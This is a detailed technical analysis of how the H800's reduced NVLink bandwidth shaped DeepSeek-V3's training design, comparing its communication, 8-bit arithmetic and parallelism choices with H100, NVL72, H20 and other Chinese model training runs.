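These blocks pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it between areas of memory, convert it between 8 and 16 bits, and add up the experts' results. The H800 has no separate hardware for these tasks. In both of its papers, DeepSeek asks chip makers to provide such hardware so that all the blocks can go back to computing.

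DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels, small programs that run on the chip. These divide the 20 blocks into ten channels. For dispatch, each channel has some threads that send over InfiniBand, some that forward from InfiniBand to NVLink, and some that receive over NVLink. The kernels move threads between these tasks as the workload changes, so data can flow over both links at the same time. DeepSeek also wrote some instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for its chips, and tuned the size of each transfer so communication would use less of the cache that the computing blocks rely on.

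Slow NVLink does not explain why DeepSeek needed as many as 20 blocks, since an H100 would also need something to forward data between the two networks. Better software has since reduced the number. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* describes a library that nearly reaches the full speed of the network cards with about four blocks, on chips of the H800's generation. DeepSeek's newer kernels also need several times fewer blocks than its first published version.

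### Eight-bit training

DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which makes accuracy harder to maintain. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so the chip has to scale each set of numbers to fit the available range before rounding them. If the set contains one very large value, most of the others end up close to zero and lose precision.

DeepSeek limited the damage from outliers by scaling values in small groups. Each run of 128 activations has its own scaling factor, and so does each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier affects only the values in its group.

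The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, keeping only about 14 bits. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. It therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit units after every 128 products. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, at 16 or 32 bits throughout.

DeepSeek checked its 8-bit training method by training two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The training error differed by less than 0.25%, which DeepSeek considers within the normal random variation between runs.

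Sending tokens in 8 bits reduces traffic, but 8-bit arithmetic is also faster, which leaves less time to transfer the remaining data during computation. If DeepSeek had used 8-bit arithmetic but still sent everything in 16 bits, its communication problem would have worsened.

DeepSeek also tried to compress the results returned by the experts. Zhao and colleagues describe a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters. But building the conversion into the communication kernels could have added 50 to 100% to the kernels' workload, so DeepSeek did not use the format.

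### Which techniques answered the export limit

These measures did not all address the same limit, though DeepSeek's papers present them together as a way to get the most from limited hardware. Compressed attention, for example, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run and has little to do with links between chips. When a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token. V3 compresses this data to about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

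| Technique | What it relieved | Was it a response to slow NVLink? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | NVLink | Yes |
| Memory savings | Chip memory | Partly, because they replaced a benefit of tensor parallelism |
| One InfiniBand card per chip | InfiniBand | Partly, but H100 servers have the same |
| One copy per node, at most 4 nodes | InfiniBand | No, it relies on NVLink being the faster link |
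| DualPipe | Waiting for expert traffic | Mostly no, since the slower link was InfiniBand |
| Blocks reserved for communication | Both links | Mostly no |
| 8-bit dispatch | Both links | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Computing speed and memory | No |
| Compressed attention | Memory when running the model | No |

Later use of the same techniques supports this division. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for training AI models, describes training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, whose NVLink was not cut for export. The engineers replaced PyTorch's standard code for expert traffic with DeepSeek's kernels, which they would have had no reason to do if the kernels were only a workaround for the H800.

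The techniques made the H800's slower NVLink less of a constraint. V3's heaviest traffic came from sending tokens to and from its experts, and NVLink was still fast enough for that.

### What came before V3

DeepSeek's engineers were saving bandwidth before the United States restricted it. Their previous cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, dates from 2021, when they worked for High-Flyer, the investment firm that DeepSeek grew out of. It had about 10,000 A100s, in the version that plugs into an ordinary server slot. At first the chips had no NVLink, and the eight chips in each node shared one 200-gigabit InfiniBand card. That is about 3 GB/s per chip, a sixteenth of the InfiniBand bandwidth each chip had in the V3 cluster.

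The team initially left out NVLink to save money. Its early models were small enough to train over slow links, and An and colleagues say that omitting NVLink also kept the system stable. When large language models arrived, the team added NVLink bridges, but these connected the chips only in pairs. The team reports that the cluster achieved 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 servers at about half the cost.

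On Fire-Flyer 2, the engineers already summed data within each node before sending it out. Their software, HFReduce, collected the gradients from all eight chips in the server's main memory, added them up, and exchanged only the sum with other nodes while the chips kept computing. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between nodes, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's standard library on the same machines. The V3 kernels similarly sum the experts' results within a node before returning them.

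The cluster also gave the company experience with training mixture-of-experts models. An and colleagues report that training a 16-billion-parameter model of this kind on 320 chips instead of 40 gave 93% of the ideal speed-up. With 640 chips, that fell to 76%.

Much of V3's design came from earlier models. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced V3's combination of many small experts and a shared one. DeepSeek-V2, a 236-billion-parameter model from the same year, added compressed attention and limited how many chips each token could be sent to. V3 limited the number of nodes instead, which suited the difference in speed between NVLink and InfiniBand. DualPipe and 8-bit training at this scale were new in V3.

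### What DeepSeek published, and what it changed later

Over several days in February 2025, DeepSeek open-sourced much of this software, including DeepEP, the communication kernels for expert traffic; DeepGEMM, the 8-bit matrix multiplication code; and DualPipe itself (Zhang, 2025, *DualPipe Explained*). DeepSeek also published recordings of how its computation and communication overlapped. The published DeepEP differs slightly from the code that the V3 paper describes, but it gives other developers a working version of the most difficult part.

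Anyone who has to train under a bandwidth limit today can therefore start from this code. DeepSeek spent years developing the methods on its own clusters, so the time it took to reach V3 is a poor guide to how long a later developer would need to adapt.

In its report on DeepSeek-V4, its next major model, DeepSeek (2026) says that it dropped one of the compromises, the limit on the number of nodes each token could be sent to, and redesigned the division of work to keep training efficient. A new kernel processes the experts of a layer in small groups, called waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and return the results of the previous one. DeepSeek found that communication within an expert layer now took less time than computation, so the system could use slower links without losing speed. It reports that the kernel gives speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times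 in ordinary use, but these figures are for running models, not training them.

The V4 report also gives a general condition for hiding expert traffic:

chip speed ÷ bandwidth ≤ operations per token ÷ bytes sent per token

Both quantities on the right are for one token and one expert. An expert has three matrices, each of size h × d, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and d is the internal width of the expert. Processing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, or 6hd in total. Sending the token to the expert at 8 bits per number and returning the result at 16 bits per number takes 3h bytes. That is 2d operations per byte.

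The larger V4 model's experts have a width of 3,072, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. V3's experts have a width of 2,048, which gives about 4.1 trillion. Sending one copy of each token per node instead of one per expert roughly doubles V3's figure for InfiniBand. A developer can therefore lower the bandwidth a model needs by making its experts wider or sending fewer copies.

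Bandwidth beyond this threshold brings little benefit, so DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for the threshold instead of always adding more.

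## How much time did the reduced bandwidth cost, and would it cost more in a larger run?

Slower NVLink probably accounted for no more than a few days of DeepSeek-V3's 54-day pre-training run. It would slow a much larger run more, because developers would need tensor parallelism to use all their chips. Today, a developer without NVLink across a whole rack loses more speed than DeepSeek did. Training a model like V3 is about a third slower, and the loss is sometimes much larger when the model generates text.

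### What DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. On 2,048 chips, that is 1,301 hours, or 54 days. According to timings that Zhao and colleagues published later, the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, which also works out to 54 days. The match leaves almost no time for breakdowns, so either DeepSeek had very few or its chip-hour total excludes the time lost to them.

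Each training step took 19.9 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Paired forward and backward chunks | 13.95 |
| Unpaired forward chunks | 1.13 |
| Unpaired backward chunks | 1.99 |
| Separate work on parameter gradients | 0.48 |
| Idle time in the pipeline (bubble) | 2.06 |
| Optimizer | 0.29 |

Utilisation was 38.9% or 43.7% of the chips' 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts attention, the part of each layer that compares tokens. The model compares each token only with earlier ones, so it needs only about half of the possible comparisons. The 43.7% figure counts all of them, while 38.9% counts only the half it needs.

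### Estimating the days lost

No one has published the same run on H100s, so any figure for the time lost is a calculation, not a measurement.

Communication took up 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks. If all 132 had been free to compute instead of 112, the run would have been faster by a factor of at most:

132 ÷ 112 = 1.18

It would have finished about 8 days sooner, in 46 days instead of 54. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the work is limited by the chip's memory, and extra blocks do not speed up that work.

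This figure leaves out the communication that DeepSeek could not overlap with computation. Unpaired forward and backward chunks took 3.1 seconds per step. If communication took as long as computation, the chips spent about half of that time waiting for data. Removing this wait too would have made the run up to 1.28 times as fast, saving about 12 days.

Both figures assume that all communication takes no time, but the export limit slowed only NVLink. V3 sent each token to about two experts per node, and NVLink could have delivered it to 3.2 in the time InfiniBand took to bring it to the node, so InfiniBand was the bottleneck. Faster NVLink would not have changed the rate at which tokens reached each node.

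Faster NVLink might have freed a few of the 20 blocks by finishing transfers inside the node sooner. If it had freed five, the run would have been about 4% faster. Five is a guess, but slow links were not the reason most of the 20 blocks were needed, since Nvidia's later software nearly fills the network with about four blocks on chips of the same generation.

| Assumption | Speed-up | Days saved |
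|---|---|---|
| Faster NVLink frees 5 of the 20 blocks | 1.04 | 2 |
| All 20 blocks are free to compute | 1.18 | 8 |
| All 20 blocks are free, and unpaired chunks never wait for data | 1.28 | 12 |

DeepSeek could have made up for even an 18% loss by adding about 370 chips, if it had been able to get them.

### V3 on H100s

Nvidia has measured how fast V3 trains on H100s, without completing a full run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,412 tokens per second per chip on 1,024 H100s. DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540. At Nvidia's speed, pre-training V3 on 2,048 H100s would take 59 days, five days more than DeepSeek took with slower links.

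The likely reason is that DeepSeek wrote its software for one model and one cluster, whereas Nvidia's has to work for many. Nvidia's test even had two advantages, since it used half as many chips, which usually makes each one more efficient, and forced the model to send every expert the same number of tokens. The comparison shows that good engineering can matter more than the NVLink cut, but not that the cut had no effect, because DeepSeek's software would probably have run faster on H100s than on H800s.

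An earlier edition of Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of training benchmarks, lists V3 at 1,297 tokens per second on the same number of H100s. Nvidia raised throughput by 9% in about six months, which is probably more than DeepSeek lost to slow NVLink.

Nvidia's engineers ran into the same bottleneck as DeepSeek, even though their chips had full-speed NVLink. They found that with standard software, expert traffic between nodes would take nearly half of each training step. They used DeepSeek's published communication kernels and overlapped the remaining traffic with computation.

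### Lost tensor parallelism and engineering time

The estimate of a few days applies to V3 as DeepSeek designed it. DeepSeek had already given up tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow NVLink, and this may also have lengthened training.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the reduced bandwidth probably added little training time. Nvidia's engineers advise developers to use as little tensor parallelism as memory allows, even with full-speed NVLink. With Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, the engineers got better performance by giving each chip whole experts than by splitting experts between chips. For V3 on H100s, they split only the parts outside the expert layers, and only between two chips, to save memory. On newer chips with more memory, they did not split layers at all.

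Engineering time is harder to estimate because DeepSeek does not say how long its engineers worked on communication between chips, and its reported chip-hours exclude earlier research and test runs. If that work delayed V3 by several months, the delay was far longer than the time slow links added to the run. But DeepSeek would have needed most of that work on H100s too, and later users of the published code, such as Nvidia's engineers, can skip much of it.

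### Why V3's utilisation looks better than it was

V3's arithmetic was mostly 8-bit, and its utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was only about 22%. Measured against the 16-bit peak, it was 43.7%, which would be good for a large model trained in 16-bit arithmetic. Parts of the model ran in 16 bits, so the fairest figure lies between the two.

Nvidia's benchmarks allow a closer comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, since they also use 8-bit arithmetic:

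| Model and chips | Useful operations per chip (trillion per second) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 on H800s (DeepSeek) | 432 | 44% | 22% |
| V3 on H100s (Nvidia) | 368 | 37% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B on H100s (Nvidia) | 784 | 79% | 40% |

Training Llama 3.1 405B gets almost twice as much useful arithmetic out of each chip as training V3. Slow NVLink explains little of the gap, because V3 does no better on H100s. The main reason is the type of model. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the training time for Llama, but less than 50% for V3. Training V3 involves more time on other work, such as sorting tokens by expert, and its small experts produce multiplications too small to use the whole chip.

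Low utilisation did not make V3 expensive to train. V3 needs about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic per token, so an H800 training V3 processed about five times as many tokens per second as an H100 training Llama.

### A dense model would have lost more

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token uses all its parameters. The slower NVLink would have lengthened its training more than V3's, because developers normally split its layers across chips by tensor parallelism. In Nvidia's benchmark, eight chips share each layer.

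By a rough calculation, communication takes about 0.12 seconds longer per 1,000 tokens on H800s than on H100s. The model has 126 layers and represents each token by 16,384 numbers, so with four AllReduces per layer, each chip sends about 33 GB for every 1,000 tokens. This takes about 0.09 seconds over an H100's NVLink at a realistic 360 GB/s, and 0.21 seconds over an H800's at 160 GB/s. In Nvidia's benchmark, eight H100s take about 0.40 seconds in total to process 1,000 tokens, including communication.

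If none of the extra 0.11 seconds overlaps with computation, training on H800s takes 1.29 times as long. That would add more than two weeks to a 54-day run. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips compute more slowly, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time and training takes about 1.15 times as long. Both figures are upper estimates, because engineers can overlap part of this traffic with computation.

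The H800's limit therefore cost little partly because DeepSeek trained a type of model that barely needs fast NVLink.

### How V3 compares with the largest runs

V3 was a small training run by the standards of 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 150 times as many. Companies now rarely publish enough to calculate these figures, and some models from 2026 probably took more than 10²⁷.

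A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 170,000 H800s three months at V3's speed per chip. Even if the percentage slowdown stayed the same, a cluster that large would lose more work in total. At 4%, it would lose the work of nearly 7,000 chips, compared with about 80 for DeepSeek.

### Which traffic grows with the cluster

The slowdown factor itself may also rise, because some kinds of communication grow faster than others. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data each form of parallelism moves per training step. The table shows the effect of using more chips for the same model and batch.

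| Method | Total data per step depends on | Effect of using more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Parameters × number of copies | Each copy sends as much as before, but has less computation to hide it behind |
| Tensor parallelism | Batch × layers × width × √(chips sharing each layer) | Four times as many chips per layer move twice as much data in total |
| Pipeline parallelism | Batch × width × number of groups | Grows in proportion to the number of groups, but from a low level |
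| Expert parallelism | Batch × layers × width | Total hardly grows, but more of it leaves the node |

Expert traffic, the heaviest in V3, is limited because once a token's experts are all on other chips, spreading them more widely does not create more copies to send. If the router chose experts at random, 87.5% of transfers would leave the node with experts spread over 8 nodes, and only 98% would with 64 nodes. DeepSeek also expects DualPipe's overlap to keep hiding the traffic in larger models, as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays the same.

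Gradient traffic is a bigger problem, because larger batches can offset it only up to a critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that for a dense model this critical size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. By that estimate, a run with 150 times V3's compute could use batches 2.3 times as large. Other measurements suggest that the critical size grows faster.

### Why larger runs need fast NVLink

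DeepSeek could avoid tensor parallelism partly because it had only 2,048 chips. To keep a pipeline full, each group of chips needs a steady supply of text. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a schedule with no idle time needs about twice as many portions of text per step as the pipeline has stages. V3's batch had 15,360 passages of text, so if each portion is one passage:

maximum number of chips ≈ 15,360 ÷ 2 = 7,680

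The number of stages cancels out, because a longer pipeline uses more chips but also needs more portions. DeepSeek was well below this limit. With a batch 2.3 times as large, a developer could use nearly 18,000 chips, about a tenth of the 170,000 needed for a run of Grok 4's size.

The developer could accept less efficient batches, leave more chips idle or split each passage between chips, which adds other communication. Otherwise, the usual solution is tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips. Using all eight chips of a node this way would raise the limit to about 140,000 chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also find that in very large clusters, tensor parallelism should grow faster than other forms of parallelism. In their simplified calculation for a dense model, a developer with 16 times as many chips should split each layer among four times as many chips, but only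 double both the number of model copies and the number of pipeline stages.

On H800s, the slowdown would then rise from V3's few per cent towards the dense model's 15 to 29 per cent. A developer with enough chips could still complete the run.

### When data movement limits all large runs

Even full-speed H100s run into the same problem in a large enough run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs, dividing the work among the chips in the best way they could find. Utilisation began to fall noticeably at about 10²⁸ operations, which is about 3,000 times V3's total and 20 times Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a twentyfold increase takes less than two years.

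Faster links between nodes would help most. With the fastest links available, the simulated run reaches about 10³⁰ operations before efficiency drops. At about 10³¹, latency makes the run impossible, however much bandwidth the cluster has. Each layer must finish before the next can start, and so must each training step, so the delays add up to a minimum training time. Developers could raise this limit by using larger batches or wider models with fewer layers.

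The simulation is optimistic for models like V3 because it sends each token to one expert instead of eight and assumes that all experts receive equal work. Its thresholds are also for full-speed H100s, not H800s. But the links between nodes set the first limit, so halving NVLink bandwidth inside the node should lower the threshold by much less than a comparable cut to network bandwidth.

### Training without rack-sized NVLink

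Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 chips by NVLink, so developers can spread a layer's experts over 64 chips without sending any tokens over InfiniBand. When Nvidia tested this with V3, the main bottleneck shifted from communication to the CPUs, which could not issue instructions to the AI chips quickly enough.

Nvidia sells chips of the same generation in both forms, which makes it possible to estimate what a developer loses without the rack. The GB300 comes in NVL72 racks and the B300 in eight-chip nodes. The April 2026 edition of Nvidia's *Performance* gives these training speeds, in tokens per second per chip:

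| Model | Chips used | GB300 (NVL72) | B300 (eight-chip nodes) | Advantage of NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 8 | 31,470 | 30,553 | 1.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64 | 19,275 | 15,114 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 235B | 256 | 6,994 | 4,865 | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 4,965 | 3,131 | 1.59 |

All four are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3 30B, a small model from Alibaba, ran on eight chips, so it needed no links outside a node. The two systems ran it about equally fast. The advantage of NVL72 grows with model size and is largest for V3. For the slightly older GB200 and B200, V3's ratio is 1.49. A run that takes 60 days on NVL72 systems would therefore take about 90 to 95 days on the same number of chips in eight-chip nodes.

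On the B300s, Nvidia's engineers kept all the experts of a layer within one node to avoid the slower network. That left each chip with more experts to store, so they had to divide the model among 16 pipeline groups instead of two. NVL72 systems also have a faster connection to CPU memory, so NVLink may not account for the whole difference.

Better tuning can narrow the gap. In an earlier 2026 edition of the benchmarks, Qwen3 235B trained at 2,644 tokens per second on B300s, and NVL72 systems were 2.5 times as fast. By April the B300 speed had risen by 84%, and the ratio had fallen to 1.44. The NVL72 systems are improving too. In the August edition of Nvidia's *Performance*, V3 runs at 6,288 tokens per second on GB300s, 27% faster than in April.

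### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Fast links can matter even more when a model generates text. Developers now generate a lot of text during training, through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. For V3, DeepSeek used only 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total, for everything after pre-training and the extension to longer texts, including reinforcement learning. But reasoning models write much longer answers, and Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck in training them.

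A model generates an answer one token at a time. Each new token has to pass through all the layers before the next can start, and V3 sends it to its experts and back in nearly every layer. Zhao and colleagues estimated the fastest possible speed for one answer, assuming that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time:

1. Each token needs about 190 KB of expert traffic per layer, so 32 tokens need about 6 MB.
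2. Over InfiniBand, at 50 GB/s, the transfer takes 121 microseconds.
3. The chips alternate between two batches to overlap communication with computation, so each layer takes twice as long, or 242 microseconds.
4. With 61 layers, one token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which is 67 tokens per second.

With NVL72's 900 GB/s, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. The calculation ignores the fixed delay at the start of every transfer, which matters more when transfers are short. Zhao and colleagues measured a delay of 3.3 microseconds for a tiny message over NVLink. With about 120 transfers per token, these delays alone would lower the speed to about 800 tokens per second.

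The limit of 67 tokens per second depends on InfiniBand, not on the export rules, so it applies equally to H100s in ordinary nodes. The limit is for one answer, and a chip can work on many answers at once. The 2025 paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives an average of 1,850 tokens per second for each H800 that DeepSeek uses to generate text.

NVL72's measured advantage is smaller than the theoretical factor of 18. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports tests from May 2026 using R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which has the same design as V3. The table compares each chip's total output when every user receives text at a given speed.

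| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | GB200 NVL72, output per chip | B200, output per chip | Advantage of NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

At low speeds, NVL72 adds little because the chips can still hide most of the communication behind computation. In the middle of the range, the slower network can no longer keep up, and the B200s lose most of their output. At very high speeds, each chip handles so few answers that both systems do best with experts spread over only eight chips, and the larger NVLink network no longer helps. (The B200s can exceed 67 tokens per second partly because these tests use a feature that predicts several tokens at once.)

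The advantage disappears if speed for each user does not matter at all. Nvidia's listed results for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, work out to about 7,300 tokens per second per chip for R1 on both GB200 NVL72 systems and eight-chip B200 servers.

How much reinforcement learning loses without NVL72 therefore depends on whether training has to wait for individual answers. If developers only need a large number of answers, they can generate them slowly in huge batches and lose little. But an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 67 minutes at 25 tokens per second, compared with 13 minutes at 125. Waiting for one such answer in each of 1,000 rounds would take 46 days at the lower speed and 9 at the higher. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new answers before the slowest ones finish, though the model then learns partly from answers that an older version of itself wrote. They can also generate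 at the higher speed on eight-chip B200 servers, but they would need more than four times as many chips as with NVL72.

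## Which other models were trained on chips with reduced or missing NVLink?

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and MiniMax trained competitive models on H800s, but their engineers handled the slow links differently. In late 2026, ByteDance and other companies found that they could train small models on desktop graphics cards that almost certainly have no NVLink.

### Models trained on A800s and H800s

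The table lists models whose developers named the chips in their own papers.

| Model | Released | Chips | Stage of training | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | September 2023 | 1,024 A800s | Pre-training | Not stated |
| Skywork-13B | October 2023 | 512 A800s | Pre-training | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | H800s, number not stated | Pre-training | 172,800 chip-hours per trillion tokens |
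| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 1,500 to 2,500 H800s | Pre-training | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 512 H800s | Reinforcement learning | About 12 days, including a trial version |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 512 H800s | Reinforcement learning | 3 weeks |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800s, number not stated | Pre-training | Not stated |

The models trained on A800s are small by current standards, with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the reduced NVLink speed does not seem to have slowed their training. Baichuan reported more than 180 trillion useful operations per second on each A800, or 58% of the chip's peak, and Skywork's developers reported 56.5%. Both percentages would be good even for chips with full-speed NVLink.

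Kimi K2, from Moonshot, is the closest match to DeepSeek-V3. It has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nine-tenths of V3's total. Shortly after its release, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMArena, where users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

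MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters. MiniMax said that renting the chips for the model's reinforcement learning cost about $535,000. In the company's own tests, M1 performed about as well as the original DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, and better than both at working with very long texts.

These papers show that several teams trained good models on the export chips, but they can't be used to estimate how often teams failed, because companies rarely publish papers about runs that went badly.

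### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the process. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a trial version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, and then for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, 5.5% of what V3's pre-training took.

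R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek used each set for 16 training steps. The full run of 10,400 steps took 650 of these rounds, each lasting 18 minutes on average.

Much of that time could have gone on waiting for the longest answers. Late in training, DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. At 67 tokens per second, the ceiling that Zhao and colleagues calculated for V3 over InfiniBand, one answer of that length takes 16 minutes. (DeepSeek predicted several tokens at once to speed this up, and most answers were much shorter.)

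### Different answers to the same bandwidth

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, but they rejected DualPipe because they judged that its second copy of the parameters would take too much memory in a trillion-parameter model. They instead used a version of the common 1F1B schedule, arranged so that the chips could still compute on one portion of text while sending another portion's tokens to the experts.

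They also spread each layer's experts over only 16 chips, while DeepSeek used 64. Sixteen chips fill two nodes, so a token's experts are on at most one other node, and at most one copy of the token has to be sent over the network, compared with up to four in V3. K2 therefore needs less network bandwidth, even though it doesn't restrict which nodes a token can be sent to.

Moonshot needed this saving because K2 has half as many attention heads as V3. Attention heads are the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. With fewer of them, the chips spend less time on attention, which leaves less computation to overlap with the expert traffic.

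This arrangement took more memory, because each chip holds 24 experts per layer, compared with four in V3. To make room, the engineers moved some activations to the servers' main memory, stored others in 8 bits and recomputed some in the backward pass. They did the arithmetic in 16 bits, so K2 also shows that a team could train a model of this size on H800s without 8-bit arithmetic.

MiniMax, by contrast, used a form of tensor parallelism for MiniMax-Text-01, the model that M1 builds on. Its engineers split individual experts across chips and overlapped the resulting traffic with the traffic that carries tokens between experts. They reported that this halved the time the chips spent only on communication.

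ByteDance has also used tensor parallelism on H800s. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* describes the training run, which used more than 9,600 of the chips.

ByteDance later moved away from tensor parallelism for mixture-of-experts models. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a system that splits the text, rather than the attention layer, across chips, which moves less data. When training a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 chips, it was 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. The paper identifies the chips only as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. ByteDance also wrote its own software to send data to and from the experts during computation, before DeepSeek released DeepEP.

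Tencent built on DeepSeek's code. On its page for DeepEP, DeepSeek credits Tencent's network engineers with changes that made the kernels up to 30% faster, but we can't tell from this which chips Tencent used to train any particular model.

The H800 could be made usable in several ways. All these teams overlapped communication with computation, but they made different choices about tensor parallelism, pipeline schedules and how widely to spread the experts.

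### Models with undisclosed chips

The developers of many leading Chinese models do not name the chips they used for training. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 and Zhipu's on GLM-4.5, both from 2025, describe the models and their training data in detail but not the hardware. Alibaba and Zhipu may well have used H800s, but they could also have used H20s, A100s bought before the restrictions, Chinese chips or chips rented abroad.

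Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, confirmed in November 2026 that the company is training the next generation of Qwen on chips it designed itself, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026).

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, only partly disclosed the hardware it used to train Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training the model on several kinds of chips, which it identifies by letter. One has the same listed speed and memory as the H20. Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on weaker ones, a saving of 20%. The paper does not say how much of the work each type of chip did, so Ling-Plus is evidence that weaker chips can train a large model, but not evidence about reduced NVLink specifically.

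### The H20: fast links and slow arithmetic

The H20 has full-speed NVLink but only about a seventh of the H800's peak speed, so its main limit is computing instead of bandwidth. A real training run would slow down less than sevenfold, because V3 used only 22% of the H800's 8-bit peak.

Each H800 did 432 trillion useful operations per second while training DeepSeek-V3, whereas the H20's 8-bit peak is 296 trillion per second. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, the same number of H20s would take 1.46 times as long, or 79 days instead of 54. At a more plausible 50%, they would take 2.9 times as long, or about 158 days.

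By comparison, slow NVLink probably delayed DeepSeek by only a few days. Engineers can run communication at the same time as computation, but when computation itself is the bottleneck, they have to buy more chips, reduce the arithmetic that the model needs, or wait.

The H20 is more useful for the part of reinforcement learning in which the model writes answers, because this depends heavily on memory speed. *StreamRL* (2025), by researchers from Peking University and the company StepFun among others, describes a system that generates answers on H20s in one data centre and updates the model on H800s in another. The paper reports that this was up to 1.33 times as cost-effective as the comparison setup.

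### Training on desktop cards

In early December 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese companies including ByteDance had found they could train AI models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. The report, Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*, relies on three people with direct knowledge of the matter.

The chip is the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia launched in September 2026 and can sell to China under current US rules. The companies' early tests showed that it could pre-train small models, according to *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean article on the report. Using many such cards raises power consumption and running costs. Neither this article nor Radar Digital's gives the size of the models, the number of cards or the loss of efficiency.

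The tests were probably modest, since ByteDance can hardly have had thousands of the cards to connect. Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). In October, *喊出300万张订单，英伟达RTX PRO 5500为何遭到提前疯抢？*, from the Chinese trade publication 雷峰网, described the card's real performance as still unproven.

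### Does the RTX Pro 5500 have NVLink?

The card almost certainly lacks NVLink. Nvidia's preliminary specifications list a PCIe Gen 5 connection, 84 GB of memory and a maximum power draw of 600 watts, according to Bianews' *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090*, the card uses the same silicon as the RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX Pro 6000. Neither of those has NVLink.

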